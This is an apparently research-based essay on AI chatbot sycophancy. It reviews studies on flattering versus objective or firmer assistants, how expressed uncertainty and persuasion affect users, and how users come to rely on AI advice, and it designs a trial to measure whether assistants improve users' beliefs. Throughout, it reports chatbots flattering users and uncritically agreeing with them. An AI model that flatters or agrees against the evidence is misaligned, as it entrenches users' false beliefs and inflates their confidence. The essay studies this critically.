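People seem to have become suspicious when a chatbot both praised and agreed with them. They were less suspicious when it agreed in a neutral tone, and one participant took that as a sign that their points were good. Sun and Wang's analysis suggests that perceived authenticity in turn affected trust. Based on the standard errors, neither row of the table shows a clear difference alone, but the contrast between the rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033). Users rated the two tones only 0.16 points apart in how complimentary they were, so this is a weak test of tone.

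Sun and Wang conclude that the adaptive chatbot with a neutral tone was best at reinforcing people's opinions. It did so for 72.9% of people, compared with 57.1% for the balanced chatbot with the same tone. But they counted an opinion as reinforced if it strengthened or stayed the same, so these figures include people the chatbot did not affect. With about 50 people in each group, the 15.8-point difference also has a margin of error of about 18 points. Average attitudes toward self-driving cars did not change significantly, though opinions could have polarized without changing the average.

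Presenting balanced viewpoints may help an assistant keep its users' trust. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people with varied political views, including people with strong conspiracy beliefs, responded well to news chatbots that did this. This finding doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

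Giving both sides equal space can mislead people if the evidence is unequal. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a conspiracy theory, and an assistant presents one fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the theory and one with a ratio of 1/3 against it. The two cancel out, and the user stays at 80%. If the assistant would pick a matching pair whether or not the theory was true, its reply is as uninformative as flattery. To be useful, the reply has to show how much of the evidence is on each side.

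### Warmth without flattery

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone did not significantly change how people judged a conflict when the content stayed the same. This suggests that an assistant can be friendly without misleading people. That may not hold if developers train the assistant to be friendly, because the training can change the content too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

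Users don't seem to like every part of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another user. Their ratings separated into three traits. People tended to view the chatbot favourably when they rated it as excited about the conversation, and unfavourably when they rated it as excessively flattering and eager to please. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations. An enthusiastic assistant that doesn't flatter might therefore regain some of the approval that the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini lost. But people also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so sycophancy and perceived empathy may be hard to separate.

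Politeness may make a chatbot less engaging. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compares three ways for a chatbot to correct what a user intends to do, and describes a trade-off between keeping people engaged and avoiding the resentment they feel when told what to do.

### Saying how sure the assistant is

An assistant that always gives an answer can discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but they almost never did when AI advice was available. They also gave correct answers about a third as often as without it, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying people for accuracy and penalising errors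 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

These experiments show that confident wrong answers are dangerous, but they don't test whether expressing doubt would prevent the harm. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

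By Bayes' rule, stating uncertainty should help because it makes a weak objection less persuasive and a strong one more persuasive. Suppose a user is 80% sure of each of two claims, and an assistant objects to both. Its objections of the first kind are right 60% of the time, and those of the second kind 90%. If the assistant doesn't say how reliable each objection is, a user who treats both as 75% reliable will end up 57% sure of each claim. If it does, the user should end up 73% sure of the first claim and 31% sure of the second. This works only if the assistant is well calibrated.

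### When the assistant should agree

Users are often right, so an assistant that objects to everything can do more damage than one that agrees with everything. In the table's example, 100 users are each 80% sure of a claim, and 80 of them are right. Each thinks the assistant is right 75% of the time, which was the adviser's accuracy in the film example. The table shows the average squared error of the users' beliefs, which is 0 if everyone is certain of the truth and 1 if everyone is certain of something false.

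| Assistant | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Gives no opinion | 0.16 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.13 |
| Always agrees | 0.18 |
| Always objects | 0.21 |

Constant objection does the most harm here because it undermines 80 correct beliefs to weaken 20 mistaken ones. If users were so overconfident that fewer than about 69 of the 100 beliefs were right, constant objection would be better than giving no opinion. An assistant that judges each claim on its merits would still do better than either extreme, as long as its judgment was reasonably good.

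A distressed user may need support more than an assessment of their claims. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) compared support from an AI with support from a person after painful experiences. People supported by an AI worried less about being judged, which improved their well-being. The studies didn't compare agreement with disagreement, so they don't show that an assistant has to endorse what a distressed person believes.

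An assistant can say that a user's hurt is understandable without saying that their partner meant to cause it. Rathje and colleagues' results give some reason to think this is safe, since chatbots that only validated people did not leave them with significantly more extreme attitudes than chatbots that only disagreed did. However, those conversations were about politics, and someone quarrelling with their partner may take sympathy to mean that they are right.

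### Influence that users have not agreed to

An assistant that is good at changing minds gains power over its users, who may only have wanted to check a fact or draft an email. It can also persuade people of false claims, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an experiment in which an assistant tries to talk people out of correct answers they are confident in.

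Some people already act on what assistants tell them. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

This objection also applies to agreeable assistants. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, a chatbot that confirmed people's guesses made them more confident in wrong answers. Users haven't consented to that influence either, and they are less likely to notice it than open disagreement.

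The objection is stronger against training a model to be as persuasive as possible, which Hackenburg and colleagues found tends to make it less accurate. Correcting users doesn't seem to require such training. In *Just the Facts*, neither telling the AI to inform instead of persuade nor warning people in advance clearly weakened its effect. A developer can therefore tell users that the assistant may challenge them, and have it present evidence they can check, probably without losing much of the benefit.

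Sun and Wang suggest letting users adjust how much an assistant adapts to their opinions. Many users would probably choose validation, which most people preferred in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues. A setting for tone would be less risky than one that let people switch off contrary facts.

### Choosing between the designs

Giving users specific evidence against a false factual claim has the strongest support, because many experiments have measured its effect on belief. Mentioning considerations on the other side of a decision, as the ordinary chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, has reasonable support. First-person statements of doubt have some direct support. Asking users for their reasons and using a warm tone to make corrections more acceptable are only plausible. Training a model to be less sycophantic clearly changes its replies,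 but the effect on users' beliefs is mostly unknown.

The hardest conflict is between correcting users' mistakes and keeping their approval. Suppose an agreeable assistant corrects 10% of its users' mistaken beliefs and a firmer one corrects 20%. If people who dislike the firmer assistant stop using AI, it will still correct more mistakes as long as it keeps more than half its users. If they switch to the agreeable assistant instead, they are no worse off than before, and everyone who stays with the firmer one benefits. So the firmer design can be better for users as a group even if it is less popular. But the company that offers it loses users, and training on users' ratings will keep pushing its models back toward agreement.

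How an assistant should reply also depends on the request. For a factual claim, such as whether films are getting longer, it should give the figures and say how sure it is. For a question of values, it can set out the considerations on each side and leave the choice to the user. When someone is upset, it can acknowledge the feeling first and still decline to confirm an accusation it cannot check.

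## How to test whether an assistant improves its users' beliefs

A developer could test whether an assistant makes its users' beliefs more accurate by running a randomised trial on claims that researchers can check. Participants might rate, from 1% to 99%, how likely it is that last year's films were longer on average than those of 1995. They would then talk to the assistant and rate the claim again. Because both ratings refer to the same claim, researchers can't mistake a change of answer for steady confidence.

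### Who talks to which assistant

One group would use the assistant as the developer sells it, and a control group would spend the same time chatting about something else. Comparing the two groups would show whether the product improves users' beliefs. To find out why, other groups would get scripted replies that agree or disagree with them, with or without specific evidence.

The researchers could make the AI right about 75% of the claims, whatever each participant thinks, and tell participants so. A verdict given without evidence would then be equally strong evidence whether it agrees or disagrees, as with the adviser in the film example. This is better than tossing a coin to decide whether a scripted reply agrees, because a verdict chosen that way carries no information about the claim. For replies that include evidence, the researchers could first check how far each one moves people who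 are 50% sure.

This rule produces all four combinations of a right or mistaken user and an agreeing or disagreeing AI.

| | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Does a correct belief become firmer? | Does the user keep a correct answer? |
| User is mistaken | Does a mistake become firmer? | Does the user accept a correction? |

The test should have the AI give evidence for both right and wrong advice, because evidence can make bad advice more convincing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI's advice more often, and the increase was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

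The closest existing experiments are in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. On the last question, the AI always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. Accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after, but average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. A developer who measured only confidence would have missed that accuracy hadn't improved.

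The last question was always one the student had been unsure about, so these results may overstate how easily an AI sways people with firmer beliefs. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so the researchers calculated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

Participants in the trial shouldn't learn the correct answers along the way, because ordinary users rarely do. In the same series of experiments, only people who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to discount an AI that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an AI that was always right.

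Participants would rate the claims again about a month later, because some effects of talking to an AI fade within weeks. After this last rating, the researchers would give everyone the correct answers. Some people will believe something false until then, so the study should use claims that are harmless to get wrong.

### Scoring the ratings

The main outcome could be the Brier score, which is the average squared error of people's stated probabilities:

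Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and N is the number of ratings. Lower scores are better. A rating of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squared error rewards honest answers, so researchers can use it to set participants' pay. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely and answers p expects a score of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is lowest when p is 0.7. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after a one-line verdict from an AI. One randomly chosen rating determined each participant's chance of winning $6. The researchers initially told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance, because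 an earlier study had found that explaining such payment rules in detail can make answers less truthful.

To measure calibration, researchers group together ratings with similar probabilities and compare each group's average rating with the share of its claims that were true:

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n × (average rating − share true)²

Here n is the number of ratings in a group. If people rate 100 claims as 80% likely to be true and only 60 are true, the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04.

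Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half the claims are true, someone who says 50% every time has no calibration error but can't tell true claims from false ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a gain in calibration, but little or no relative gain in the ability to tell two kinds of cell apart, among people who learned to classify cell images with an AI's predictions. A trial should therefore report the Brier score as well as the calibration error.

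### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers who study decisions made with AI have often counted how many people change their answer to match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction and distinguishes it from appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it helps and ignoring it when it doesn't. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure appropriate reliance with two rates:

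- Relative AI reliance is the share of mistaken users who switch to the right answer after receiving correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of correct users who keep their answer after receiving wrong advice.

They tested these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave only its verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When it also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rates were 38.9% and 69.5%.

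People switched to wrong answers 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right ones. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the remaining 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were reluctant to switch at all and hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. With the highlighted words, they switched to right answers 38.9% of the time and to wrong answers 30.5% of the time, which is better evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

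Neither rate includes cases in which the AI agrees with the user's first answer, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the user relied on the AI. This omission is serious in a study of sycophancy, where the main danger is that the AI agrees with mistaken users. Probability ratings cover these cases because they show whether a mistaken user became more confident.

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance.

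### Why the amount of disagreement is the wrong target

Suppose 1,000 users each answer a two-choice question, and 600 are right. An honest AI is right 80% of the time, independently of what the users think, so it contradicts 320 of the 400 mistaken users and 120 of the 600 correct ones. Assume that 45.7% of contradicted users switch answers, the rate in the symptom-checker experiment, whether the AI is right or wrong, and that nobody switches when the AI agrees with them.

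| Assistant | Users contradicted | Mistakes corrected | Correct users misled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 440 | 146 | 55 | 69.1% |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Always disagrees | 1,000 | 183 | 274 | 50.9% |
| Disagrees with a random 44% | 440 | 80 | 121 | 56.0% |

The honest assistant and the random one disagree equally often, but one raises accuracy by 9 points and the other lowers it by 4. A developer who set a target for how often the assistant should disagree could not tell them apart. The results in all four rows follow from one formula:

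final accuracy = users' accuracy + switch rate × (AI's accuracy − users' accuracy)

An assistant that always agrees with its users is exactly as accurate as they are, so it can't improve their answers. One that always disagrees is right only 40% of the time, so the answers of users who listen to it get worse.

Kovach and colleagues tested a real case similar to the honest assistant. The AI was right about 76.3% of the photographs, and participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. By the formula, we would expect this gain if about 30% of the people it contradicted had switched.

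Users in the example would be most accurate, at 80%, if they switched every time the AI contradicted them. But their relative self-reliance would then be zero, because they would give up every correct answer that the AI disputed. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should instead compare users with a rational person who has the same information. They measure separately how much users lose by following advice too often or too rarely and how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. If users in the example have no way to spot the AI's mistakes, their whole 10.9-point shortfall comes from following it too rarely.

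You also can't tell from final accuracy alone how people used the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that if an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow 30% of its advice and people who follow 90% can both end up 60% accurate. To get that result, the first group would have to follow only correct advice, while the second would have to reject only correct advice.

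Constant agreement can do harm even though accuracy stays at 60%. If the users in the example start out 60% sure of their answers, they are well calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24. Suppose an assistant they believe is right 80% of the time then agrees with them. By Bayes' rule, their confidence rises to 86%. They are still right only 60% of the time, so their Brier score worsens to 0.31. They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% for every answer.

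### How many participants the trial needs

To compare responses to agreement and disagreement, researchers should convert ratings of confidence to the logarithm of the odds, because people who are already sure have little room to move up on a percentage scale. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by less than 1 percentage point when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, their average belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6%.

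The ceiling explains the small rise in belief but not the large fall. Given the AI's accuracy, and assuming its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, Bayes' rule would have left average belief at about 91% or higher. So the participants responded too strongly to a bare contradiction. But they had little reason to care about a stranger's age, and they might defend a political belief more firmly.

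Suppose the trial has three groups of equal size, in which the AI agrees, disagrees or talks about something else. The effect of agreement is the agreement group's average change minus the control group's, and the effect of disagreement is the control group's average change minus the disagreement group's. Subtracting the second effect from the first counts the control group twice, which makes the comparison noisier. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between the two effects, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

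n = 7.85 × 6 × (s/d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of individual changes. The standard errors that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.94 points on their confidence scale, close to the average rise of 0.96 points after agreement. If s is likewise equal to the effect of agreement in the new trial, and disagreement has half that effect, then s/d is 2. Each group needs about 190 people, or 570 in all.

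About 63 people per group would be enough to detect any effect of disagreement. But if disagreement has 80% of the effect of agreement, s/d is 5, and detecting the difference between them takes nearly 1,200 people per group. Making the same comparison among mistaken users alone requires that many mistaken users in each group. Having each person rate several claims would reduce the total, but not in proportion to the number of claims, because one person's ratings tend to be similar.

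### Questions with no right answer

Some personal questions involve a prediction that researchers can score later. Users deciding whether to confront a friend can estimate how likely the friend is to apologise. A month later, the researchers can ask those who confronted their friend whether the friend apologised.

In a dispute, researchers can detect some errors without knowing who is right. They could describe the same quarrel to two groups from opposite sides and ask each group how likely an independent panel is to take their side. If the panel has to choose one side, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Suppose each group says 60% before talking to the assistant and 75% afterwards. The total has risen from 120% to 150%, and the average Brier score has worsened from 0.26 to 0.31, whichever side the panel would choose. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* used paired descriptions in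 a similar way to test models, but not users' beliefs.

Users' certainty is a poor substitute for accuracy on questions without a correct answer, because it may reflect flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty significantly more than an ordinary one, but only in tasks without a correct answer.

If a choice depends entirely on the user's values, researchers can ask the user for the best reasons on each side before and after the conversation, to test whether the assistant helped the user understand the decision. Researchers can also check a month later whether the user still stands by the choice. On either measure, they should not count a change of mind as a success in itself.
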